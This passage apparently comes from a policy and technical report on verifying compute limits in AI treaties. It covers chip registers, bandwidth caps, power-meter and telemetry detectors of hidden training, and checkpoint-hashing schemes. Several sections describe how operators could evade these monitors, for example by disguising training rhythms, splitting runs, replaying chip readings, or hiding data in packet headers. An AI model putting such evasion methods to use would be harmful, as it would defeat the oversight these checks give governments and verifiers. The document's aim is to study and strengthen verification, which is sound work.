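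The key is the method's weak point. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location by having another device near the server answer in its place. The method also needs new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one, and probably better protection against tampering than chips now have. Its advantages are that it requires no visits and need not reveal more than the chip's general location. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes a US bill on the subject, calling the on-chip mechanisms it would mandate untested and potentially infeasible.

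**Satellite and energy data.** Large data centres are visible from above and need a lot of electricity. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the 32,000 chips for a hidden 10^26 run need about 45 megawatts, which is hard to conceal at a single site. The 3,200 chips for 10^25 need only 4.5 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. A site's power supply also limits how many chips it can run, so a verifier can compare that limit with the import records. Malaysia may soon have both figures. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

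Outside estimates are still far too rough to close a budget to within 3 per cent. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that rented foreign capacity made up more than a third of China's compute. By November, using a new model of the Chinese total, it had lowered that estimate to about a fifth. Such data are better for finding large sites missing from the register. ChinaTalk counted, from Epoch AI's tracking, that sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added the equivalent of 0.7 million H100s between January and October 2026.

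### A current rule that depends on counting chips

The United States controls exports of advanced chips to China, but until recently a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule published on 19 November, restricts exports and transfers of these chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply "significant volumes of compute" to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a US list of restricted countries that includes China. The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for them to use American chips to train advanced models.

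Suppliers need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives such a company access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP) (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the number format. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Unlike a count of FLOP, TPP doesn't change when a chip doubles its speed by halving the precision.

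The threshold applies to capacity, so checking it does not require measuring utilisation or how long a job ran. It can still be converted into total compute. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP yields about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year. A customer just below the American threshold would therefore need slightly more than a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

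A customer could try to rent from ten data centres, each just below the threshold, and finish the same run in 39 days. To prevent this, the rule adds up "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, but each operator would have to find out about the other nine rentals. Suppliers are liable for what they know, and under US export law knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). They must ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese-owned, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The count therefore depends largely on questionnaires about ownership. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers and operators to the information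 they now need about their customers' customers.

Applying the rule also requires knowing what the chips are used for. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which videos to show on social media. ChinaTalk reports that the company running the two largest Johor sites gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a single customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. A register of chips doesn't show whether they are ranking videos, which is exempt, or training a language model, which is not. Data centres inside the United States also appear to fall outside the rule, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.

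The rule's effect depends on the share of rented compute it stops. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points stopped delays the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Uncertainty about that share explains about half the spread in the model's results. A treaty verifier would face the same uncertainty about chips missing from the register.

### Six layers of evidence

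Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared work into two tasks. Verifiers must account for all use of known AI data centres and establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Separately, they must check declared work, for example whether an operator produced a model in the way it claims. After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which would in its full form cover all of these tasks.

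| Layer | How it would work | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers may be untrustworthy; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
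| Analog sensors | Meters show how much computing took place, and trusted chips check the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected, non-public channels | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
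| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Several layers can catch more violations than one because an operator has to defeat all of them. Three layers that each caught 70 per cent of violations would together miss fewer than 3 per cent if their failures were independent. If all three failed in the same cases, they would miss 30 per cent, the same as one layer alone.

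Some of the six methods share a weakness, though Baker and colleagues describe them as largely independent. Network taps and analog sensors both need computing clusters that each side trusts, which don't exist yet. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if a state confines the secret to a small, loyal team.

The layers also differ in readiness. States could set up the three that rely on people with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. For the next few years, then, a verifier using the scheme would rely mostly on human sources, which may reveal that a hidden run exists but are poorly suited to closing a budget to within 1 per cent. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful about one kind of device, a tamper-proof processor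 that sits beside each AI chip and can record its memory or control which other chips it connects to. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

### Making chips unsuitable for large training runs

A verifier can also reduce the number of chips whose use it has to check by showing that some could not have taken part in a large run, whatever they were doing. Scher and Thiergart would do this by limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything outside.

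The idea works because training and inference produce very different amounts of traffic. When many groups of chips train one model together, each group processes different examples and works out how every parameter should change. The groups must then combine these results, called gradients, before they continue. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, each exchange involves about 200 gigabytes. A group answering users' questions sends out only text. If 128 chips generate 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, they send 0.4 megabytes a second.

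Suppose the verifier caps the outside link at one megabyte a second. Inference would fit easily within that limit, but a single exchange of gradients would take 2.3 days, and 10,000 exchanges would take 63 years. A group of 128 chips training alone, each capable of 10^15 FLOP a second and running at 40 per cent utilisation, would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

This would make the budget much easier to balance. If 800,000 of the million chips are in such groups, the verifier has to account closely for only the other 200,000. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take up 16 per cent of those chips' time over 90 days, compared with 3.2 per cent of the whole fleet's. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take up 1.6 per cent. Scher and Thiergart think the limits need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring, but don't require access to the operator's code.

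Distributed training could reduce the advantage. Developers can compress the gradients, or let each group of chips train alone for hundreds of updates between exchanges. If they cut the traffic a thousandfold, the 63 years in the example would become 23 days. Such methods tend to need more operations for the same result, especially with hundreds of groups, but a state determined to evade a treaty might accept the inefficiency. The verifier can't lower the cap much in response, because inference needs almost half of it.

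Reinforcement learning raises a more basic objection because most of its computation can be inference. Each group could run its own copy of the model, attempt problems and send back the text of its attempts with their scores. From outside, this traffic would look much like answers to customers. A smaller, well-connected cluster would collect the attempts and update the parameters. If generating attempts took 90 per cent of the computation in a 10^26 run, the central cluster would need only 6.9 million chip-hours. The verifier would again be looking for 1.6 per cent of the unrestricted chips' time.

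Connection limits could still slow the groups down by capping incoming data, because the groups need the updated parameters, but operators could get around much of the delay. At one megabyte a second, a new copy of the 100-billion-parameter model would take 2.3 days to arrive, and by then the attempts would come from an outdated version. However, reinforcement learning can tolerate some delay, and an operator could send only a compressed description of the changes, which would arrive in 33 minutes if it were a hundredth of the size. Someone could also carry the parameters in on a drive, so the cameras and inspections would have to continue.

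Another reply is that the limits still hinder pre-training, which a model has usually gone through before reinforcement learning starts. That is a good reply only until the operator has a strong model or can download one. The verifier could instead check where the generated text goes, because reinforcement learning attempts return to a training cluster, while ordinary answers go to customers. This would solve much of the problem, but it would require monitoring the operator's traffic, which the method was meant to avoid.

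Scher and Thiergart restrict their proposal to pre-training and accept that agreements may later have to cover inference or post-training. For pre-training, the proposal usefully reduces the number of chips a verifier must watch. It would not enforce a threshold that includes reinforcement learning, as the European and Californian thresholds both do.

### What the verifier learns besides the count

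Accounting for chip-hours more precisely requires more detailed information, some of which is valuable to a rival. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, compares the problem to the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. These figures reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a technical calculation, and inspections also created opportunities for espionage. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which required intrusive checks.

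The number of inspections is hard to settle on technical grounds. If one of 50 data centres hosts a secret run, three random visits have a 6 per cent chance of including it and seven have a 14 per cent chance. Neither number offers much assurance unless inspectors have other evidence of where to go, and each visit would expose the secrets of the site inspected.

War on the Rocks draws on arms-control scholars' finding that agreements are easiest to verify when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and is kept separate from it. Missile silos meet both conditions, while biological weapons meet neither because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent. AI data centres fall in between. They are large and need conspicuous amounts of power, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and the military.

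A monitor with data on chip inventories, connections and utilisation could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. Even totals reported over time could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how often its chips fail. The monitor could also keep the data and analyse them years later with better AI. Improved analysis makes violations easier to detect, but it also makes each disclosure more damaging to the country that agreed to it.

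Baker and colleagues would limit the exposure by monitoring only computing on the scale of thousands of chips for several months and analysing the data with methods that keep it confidential. War on the Rocks goes further and proposes that the inspected party be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, but says it is conjecture that this could be done reliably against a hostile state.

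A lower threshold would probably require an operator to reveal more. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and most chips in restricted groups, monthly totals for each site might be enough, since a hidden run would take up a sixth of the remaining capacity. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would probably need records of individual jobs, which show what a laboratory is working on.

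## Power meters and chip readings

An operator's records show how long its chips were assigned to a job, but not how many operations they performed. Power readings can partly fill that gap because every operation takes energy. A verifier might use them to estimate the total number of operations, which matters for thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. It might also use them to tell whether the chips were training a model at all. That would be enough to check an agreement that allowed only inference at a site, since any amount of training there would break the rules.

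### Estimating operations from power

To estimate operations from power, the verifier first runs jobs with a known number of operations and works out the energy per operation. It then divides the energy of an unknown job by that figure. If each operation took 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a job that used 56 gigawatt-hours for computing would have performed about 10^26 FLOP.

Two small experiments in 2026 tried this. The first used an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a hobbyist's single-board computer with a small AI chip. The experimenter ran a script that imitated language-model training on random tokens, in 26 configurations that varied in model size, text length and other settings. Real developers try to keep their chips busy, so the analysis included only the 21 configurations in which the chip was busy at least 80 per cent of the time. (This is not the same as 80 per cent utilisation,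 because a busy chip can still run well below its peak speed.) The experimenter calibrated the estimator on 14 of these configurations and tested it on the other seven, repeating this for 200 random splits. The average error was 4.5 per cent, but in 59 per cent of the splits at least one job had an error above 10 per cent.

The second experiment used two V100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that are several generations old, joined by a fast link and training one model together. The estimator started with three signals from the chips' own sensors: power, the share of time the memory was active, and the amount of data crossing the link. It combined them as follows:

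FLOP = (net energy − memory energy − link energy − overhead) / energy per operation

Net energy is the total minus what the chips use when idle. The memory and link terms subtract the energy spent moving data, and the overhead term subtracts a fixed amount of power for running any job. The conversion rates come from calibration.

To get the true count, the experimenter used software that records the size of every multiplication in the training script. Multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix takes about 2mkn operations. Of 91 configurations, 88 passed the 80 per cent test, and the experimenter ran each of them ten times. The experimenter used two thirds for calibration and one third for testing, again with 200 random splits.

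The median error was 15.1 per cent with all three signals and 12.9 per cent with power alone. The power reading already includes the energy for memory and the link, though the experimenter had expected the extra signals to explain variations that power missed. The memory signal was also crude, because it showed how often the memory was active, and the estimator converted this into an amount of data by assuming that the memory always ran at full speed. Fitting more conversion rates to weak signals probably overfitted the estimator to quirks of the calibration jobs. A small neural network given the three signals, the duration and some ratios between them had the lowest median error, at 10.4 per cent.

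An error of 10 per cent is well within the 30 per cent that the European Commission allows in providers' own estimates. But a power estimate covers everything the chips did, including the repeated forward passes that the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum leave out. A verifier would have to correct for such differences before comparing the estimate with a legal threshold.

### What under-reporting does to a threshold

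The experimenter then tried to mislead the V100 estimator with five kinds of disguise, each limited to twice the chip-hours of the same job done normally. The strongest raised the median error to about 25 per cent. In the worst case, the estimate was 41 per cent below the number of operations the chips had performed. The neural network was the most accurate estimator for undisguised jobs but also the easiest to mislead. The most effective disguises added little chip time, but the experiment didn't test whether a model trained that way would learn properly.

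If a reading is 41 per cent too low, it shows 59 per cent of the true figure, so a run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP could read as 1.0 × 10^26. To catch every run above 10^26, the verifier would have to set the alarm at a reading of 5.9 × 10^25. Honest developers would then trigger it with runs well below the limit. A run of 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP would trigger it if the estimator read 10 per cent high, and most honest runs between 6 × 10^25 and 10^26 would need some further check.

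Another disguise caused the software that detects when a job starts and ends to record one run as four, without affecting the estimate. Four readings of 3 × 10^25 operations would each be too low to trigger the alarm, although the whole run had passed 10^26. A verifier could avoid this by adding up all the operations at a site over several months, but the total would then include permitted work.

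The 41 per cent is also only the worst result found by one person, who designed both the estimator and the disguises, working on two old chips. A government with more time and staff might find better disguises.

### How much a power record leaves open

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computation an operator could hide even from a power meter with no error. Hiding computation is possible because the energy used per operation varies. On one A100, they measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation, a 25-fold range. Changing the number format alone changed the energy per operation 13.5-fold. Changing the numbers being multiplied changed it almost twofold, because a chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, and some data cause more switching than others.

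Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation may have cost anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The verifier can't raise an alarm over an energy total that honest work might have produced, so it has to allow for the higher cost. If the true cost was the lower one, the difference could have paid for other operations:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × (2.19 − 1.10) + uncertain overhead) / 0.51

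The energies are in picojoules, and 0.51 is the lowest energy that Kimpson and colleagues found for an additional operation. The overhead is the power the chip draws apart from the computation, and they could estimate it only to within 41 watts.

For an A100 with declared work at 42 per cent of its peak speed, uncertainty about the energy used per operation leaves 143 watts unexplained, and the overhead adds another 41. Those 184 watts could power about 3.6 × 10^14 hidden operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak. The ratio can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so this many 8-bit operations would just fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

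The 1.16 is an upper bound, because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. If the verifier could re-run the declared work under known operating conditions, the upper bound would fall to 0.059 with the tightest restrictions they considered.

That is a large improvement, but 0.059 of a large fleet's capacity is still a lot of computation. A million chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, could perform 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. If the A100 result applied to them, the verifier could not rule out 4.6 × 10^26 hidden FLOP, enough for four runs at the Californian threshold. The verifier could rule out a single run at that threshold only if the fleet had fewer than about 220,000 chips.

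These results are compatible with the 10.4 per cent error on the V100s. That estimator was used only on ordinary training in one number format, on chips it had learned from, whereas the ceiling allows for anything the hardware can do. Power readings can therefore confirm an honest developer's figure fairly well, and a gross mismatch would deserve investigation, but they are much weaker evidence that a dishonest operator did nothing else.

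### Why training leaves a rhythm

In large training runs, the chips usually all calculate at the same time, then all stop to exchange gradients. The exchange uses less power than the calculation, and every step waits for the slowest chip, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second, dropping by roughly 30 per cent during the exchange.

Inference is less regular because a server answering questions constantly adds new requests and removes finished ones. Separate servers don't need to stay in step, so the rises and falls in their power use partly cancel out. If 10,000 chips each varied independently by 100 watts, their total would typically vary by about 10 kilowatts, compared with a megawatt if they varied in step.

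A single chip has no other chips to wait for, so the training cycle changes its power draw much less, by only about 0.4 per cent on one A100. But a fast enough sensor can pick up other signs, such as a brief dip in power when the chip updates the parameters, because it then spends more time moving data than calculating.

Average power is a less reliable clue. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, but the verifier doesn't know how many tokens the chips processed.

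### Readings from inside the chips

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They sampled these once a second, which doesn't slow the chips down or reveal the model's parameters or data. Their 1,404 runs covered training, inference and other work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. They measured all the data, using nine chip models and machines with up to eight chips.

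The detector is a random forest, a set of several hundred decision trees that vote on whether a stretch of readings comes from training. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time on runs left out of its training data, catching 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 per cent of other work. It was also more than 99 per cent accurate on undisguised jobs from a chip model that was left out of that data. A regulator could therefore use one detector on hardware that the detector was not trained on.

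Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds alternately disguising training and improving the detector. Once the detector had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Disguises it had no examples of are a fairer test, and it caught an average of 92.2 per cent of these across 20 families. It caught 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest ones, which were designed by an attacker who knew how an earlier version of the detector worked.

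At least 99.6 per cent of disguised training on several chips was detected, a higher rate than on one chip. This is encouraging because large runs need many chips, but the tests used at most eight, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect the overhead of disguising training to be prohibitive at that scale, but they have not tested this.

### One meter for a whole site

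A meter on a building's power supply works without access to individual chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector that looks for the once-a-second rhythm in such a meter's readings. They tested it on simulated power records because real ones from large sites are proprietary. They based the training simulation on published measurements, but created the inference simulation themselves and haven't checked it against measured data.

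The rhythm is hard to follow because its speed drifts as chips heat up or networks get congested. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with no drift but only 23 per cent with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a tracking technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It divides the record into short periods, measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency, and finds the strongest path whose frequency changes only gradually from one period to the next. In five-minute windows, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

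The meter can be quite simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent, because a meter that slow can't properly record a cycle that lasts about a second.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight types of disguise. The strongest hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute windows without slowing the chips down, but the model learned less from each token. In a test with a small, 30-million-parameter model, reaching the same result took 93 per cent more compute, or 81 per cent more after careful tuning. If that held for large models, a hidden run that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 million chip-hours instead of 69 million. The verifier would then have a better chance of noticing the missing chip-hours.

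A test that combined all the windows over a day caught 87 per cent of the runs with this disguise. Further days of testing would not catch the rest at the same rate. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence didn't build up at all, so the test would never have caught them.

Some other limits would matter in practice:

- The training runs made up 90 per cent of the AI power in the main tests and at least 20 per cent in the others. A run using 3 per cent of a huge site's chips might be harder to find.
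- The meter detects a rhythm, and some permitted work has one too. Large batches of inference can repeat in a regular cycle, and on one A100 the chip's own power controls produced a slow oscillation.
- Batteries that smooth the load for the electricity grid could remove the rhythm before it reached the meter. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.
- The detector covers only training that proceeds in step, at the speeds it searches. Reinforcement learning, much of which resembles inference, may not leave the same pattern.

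### A probe on each chip

A sensor on a chip's power cable gives a much more detailed signal. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The probe took ten million readings a second. Their detector distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it.

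Another 680 recordings were of disguised training. A detector trained on other disguises caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of the four types of disguise. Under the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 per cent, and adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. With a 69 per cent cut, a 90-day run would take 290 days.

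Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the same kind of chip in a similar way, but his detector learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of AI training. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours on one H200, using one model with 168 million parameters.

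The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It then ran continuously on a day of recordings in which Kimpson hid short episodes of training among inference. It detected all 188 episodes it was scored on, typically within three seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

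These results are better than those of the other detectors, but the test was easier in some ways. Kimpson didn't adapt the disguises to the detector or include the type that had given Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble. The declared work was also very uniform. When he left prompt-reading out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged all the prompt-reading. A company serving dozens of models would have to record each kind of work on several days. In a separate check, a detector using a reference recorded over a few minutes on one day flagged 29 per cent of ordinary text generation on other days.

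Kimpson also found that the earlier detectors didn't transfer well to his recordings. One published version of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector flagged all the prompt-reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4 per cent of it but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. This happened even though both studies used the same type of chip and similar probes, so 97 per cent accuracy in one laboratory is weak evidence of how a detector would perform in a commercial data centre.

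### False alarms across a fleet

A false-alarm rate that looks small in a laboratory can produce too many alarms to manage. The table applies the published rates to honest operators, assuming that the rates stay the same at scale and that the detectors classify each window separately.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Where it runs | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 3.06 per cent of 30-second windows | 100,000 chips | 8.8 million a day |
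| Kimpson | One in 8.8 hours per chip | 100,000 chips | 270,000 a day |
| Kimpson and colleagues, single windows | 1 per cent of five-minute windows | 50 sites | 144 a day |
| Kimpson and colleagues, whole-day test | 0.1 per cent of days | 50 sites | 18 a year |

The second row depends on a single alarm, so the true rate could be very different. Most of the 8.8 hours were idle time. The detector raised no alarm while the chip was generating text, but that recording lasted only 28 minutes, too short to exclude a rate of six alarms an hour.

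A detector that catches nearly all hidden training can still raise mostly false alarms. In a fleet of a million chips, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy 3,200 chips for 90 days. If the other chips were doing permitted inference, Rahman and Tajdari's detector would at any moment correctly flag almost 3,200 chips and wrongly flag about 30,500, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. For a run of 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 chips, about half the flags would be correct.

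The verifier could wait for several flags in a row before acting. If errors were independent, a detector with a 3.06 per cent false-flag rate would raise three false flags in a row about three times in 100,000. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a permitted job that resembles training will keep resembling it. The verifier could also raise the detector's threshold, but the detector would then miss more training.

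The whole-day test for a site's power meter leads to the most manageable number of investigations. If real sites behave like the simulated ones, there would be 18 a year across 50 sites, which an inspectorate could plausibly handle. Each investigation would have to establish what the chips were doing. An alarm from Kimpson's detector shows only that the work didn't match the declaration. The detector raised an alarm almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged a job that performed the steps of training but discarded every update, so no model improved.

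### The operator's readings and the verifier's meter

Detection also depends on genuine readings. Rahman and Tajdari's data come from counters inside the chip, which software reports. An operator who controls that software could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that improving the detector would not solve this. The V100 experiment has the same weakness, because its power figures also came from the chips.

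Rahman and Tajdari accept that their method needs three protections: counters that the operator can't alter, signatures that tie each reading to a specific chip and time, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. Kimpson and colleagues note that the secure reading paths and monitoring firmware these protections would require don't exist yet. The problem is smaller when a cloud company monitors its customers, because the cloud company controls the machines and can read the counters itself. Chip readings are therefore more useful for checking a developer that rents its chips than one that owns them.

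A verifier with its own power meter doesn't have to rely on the operator's software, but it still has to protect the meter from tampering and make sure that no power reaches the chips by another route. In Kimpson's experiment, for instance, the probe did not measure the current that the chip drew through its slot in the server.

An outside meter can also test the chips' own readings. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a small scale by comparing a desktop computer's chip readings with those of a smart plug for 49 workloads. In a data centre, reported figures that added up to far less than the metered supply would be suspicious, but this check would not catch invented figures with a plausible total.

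More detailed measurements could expose the operator's models. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that recovered the design and even the parameters of models from physical signals. An honest developer has good reason to refuse a rival's probe on every chip but might accept a meter on the building, which reveals less. A site also needs only one or a few meters, instead of 100,000 probes.

Even a trusted meter may depend on untrusted calibration. Kimpson's detector needs recordings of permitted work from the operator's own chips. If those recordings included training, the detector could treat training as normal and raise no alarm. In another test, an inconsistent set of recordings made it miss all 188 episodes, and it raised no alarms on declared work. A verifier would therefore need to supervise the recordings and later run known training jobs to check that the alarm still works. Those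 jobs have to closely resemble the hidden work, because in one case the detector still caught ordinary training but missed a disguised run.

Many agreements would also allow some training. A site might have permission to fine-tune models, or to train them up to 10^25 FLOP, and these jobs also leave a rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can't identify which job produced a rhythm or how large that job is. The verifier would have to estimate the size from the total energy, which could miss a great deal of hidden computation unless the verifier can also check the declared work.

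## Re-running samples and cryptographic proofs

The most direct way to check declared work is to repeat it. Repeating all of it would take about as many chips as the operator used, so the verifier repeats a random sample. The operator has to finalize its records before it learns which parts the verifier will repeat. Otherwise, it could correct only those parts.

An operator can commit to a record without showing it by handing over the record's cryptographic hash, a short string that a public formula calculates from the file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. The hash also doesn't reveal the file. The record may still be false, so the verifier has to test its contents.

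### Shavit's scheme for training runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how this could apply to training. (Chinchilla is a language model that he uses as an example.) The scheme has six steps:

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days, software built into each chip pauses the work and copies the model parameters in the chip's memory. The operator keeps the copy. The hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the verifier trusts.
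2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run. This contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register, check them for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator has to produce a transcript that leads to those parameters.
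5. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
6. If the results match, the verifier uses the transcript to check the rule, for example by calculating the total FLOP.

The pauses have to come at random times because an operator that knew the schedule could load harmless parameters just beforehand. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy contains only a fragment of it. But even a fragment has millions or billions of numbers, all of which depend on the run's data and settings up to that moment. To pass off a forbidden run as a permitted one, the operator would need a permitted training history that ended in the same numbers.

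Shavit calculated that, for an operator with 100,000 H100s and a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP, inspecting 771 chips a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation within 30 days of its end. The figure applies to training runs that use at least twice the threshold. A copy of the weights made before a run reached the threshold doesn't show a violation, since the operator could have stopped training at that point.

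Developers' own records may not show that a declared run began from the parameters of a "discarded experiment". The scheme would also reveal this, because Shavit would make every run start from random numbers that a known formula generates from a short seed. The verifier could recalculate those numbers, and parameters left over from an earlier run would not match.

Shavit's paper describes a design and lists several obstacles to building it. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The software on the chip can't easily distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. A government with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, and the scheme relies on inspectors noticing the damage.

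### Why repeated runs differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An AI chip splits long sums among many small units, and different chips and software split them differently.

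In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so small differences grow. The verifier therefore accepts a repeated segment if

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the operator's checkpoint and W′ is the verifier's result. The left-hand side is the distance between them, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching parameters. The tolerance, ε, depends on the rounding noise and the number of steps in the segment. A verifier could set it by repeating known segments many times on the relevant machines and choosing a value slightly above the largest distance it found.

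A wide tolerance makes forgery easier, because if a forger can place false checkpoints closer together than ε, each one may pass the comparison although nobody did the training. Shorter segments allow a smaller tolerance but require more checkpoints. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the parameters alone take up 810 gigabytes, so 100 checkpoints need 81 terabytes.

### Proof of learning and proof of training data

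Shavit took the idea of comparing segments from proof of learning, a method that Jia and others proposed in 2021 for settling who owns a model. The method assumes that only the real developer has the full training history. Checking that history took much less computation than repeating the run, and the check was meant to stop a thief who had only the finished model and the unordered training data. But later researchers forged histories that passed the original check. When Shavit reviewed the field in 2023, every version still relied on rules of thumb, and none had a proof of security.

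An agreement on training needs stronger evidence, a proof of which data and settings produced the model. The cheat here would be the developer, who has the genuine transcript and only needs to alter it. A state might also be willing to use more computation to forge the transcript than the training run used.

Shavit suggests two partial defences. The operator could commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know which parameters the chips will record. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a forger has to guess them. The first defence doesn't extend easily to reinforcement learning, because the training data don't exist in advance.

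These ideas have not yet led to a working system. In June 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) stated that no technical means existed to check a developer's claims about its training.

### Recording a data centre's traffic

Shavit's scheme depends on chips with trustworthy logging. Newer designs leave the chips unchanged and record what passes through the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit between a data centre and the outside world and hash everything that enters or leaves. The verifier receives only the hashes, but can later pick some at random and demand the original data, which the operator has to store.

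The device also removes hidden messages from the traffic. Every packet has a header with some fields that the sender can fill in freely. An operator could use these fields, or the exact timing of packets, to send out secret results, so the device overwrites the fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together, and evens out the timing.

The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how an audit might then proceed. The operator feeds the requested data into a sealed room inside its own facility. The room contains at least three small computing clusters with no outside connection, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the work and tests it against the agreed rules. Nothing leaves the room unless the clusters agree, and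 by default the output is little more than a list of the hashes they checked.

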